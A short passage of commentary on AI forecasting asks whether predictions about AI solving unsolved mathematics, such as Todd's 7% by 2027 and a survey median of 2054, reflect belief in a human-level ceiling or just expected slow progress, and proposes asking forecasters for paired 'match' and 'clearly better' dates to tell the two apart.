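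The forecast about unsolved mathematics better fits a belief that AI would stall at human level, because nobody had solved those problems. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving them by the end of 2027. One of his reasons was that he expected a larger gap between solving problems with known answers and having genuinely new insights, which is close to de Neufville's earlier view. But his other reason was that he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast, which is again ordinary underestimation. The survey's median of 2054 could likewise reflect a belief that AI would stall at human level, or only that it would take decades to get there.

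To distinguish belief in a ceiling from an expectation of slow progress, someone would have to ask the same forecasters when AI will match the best human at each task and when it will be clearly better. Forecasters who believe in a ceiling would leave a long gap between the two dates, while those who merely expect slow progress would put both dates late. Todd's comparison has too few such pairs of dates to tell the two groups apart.
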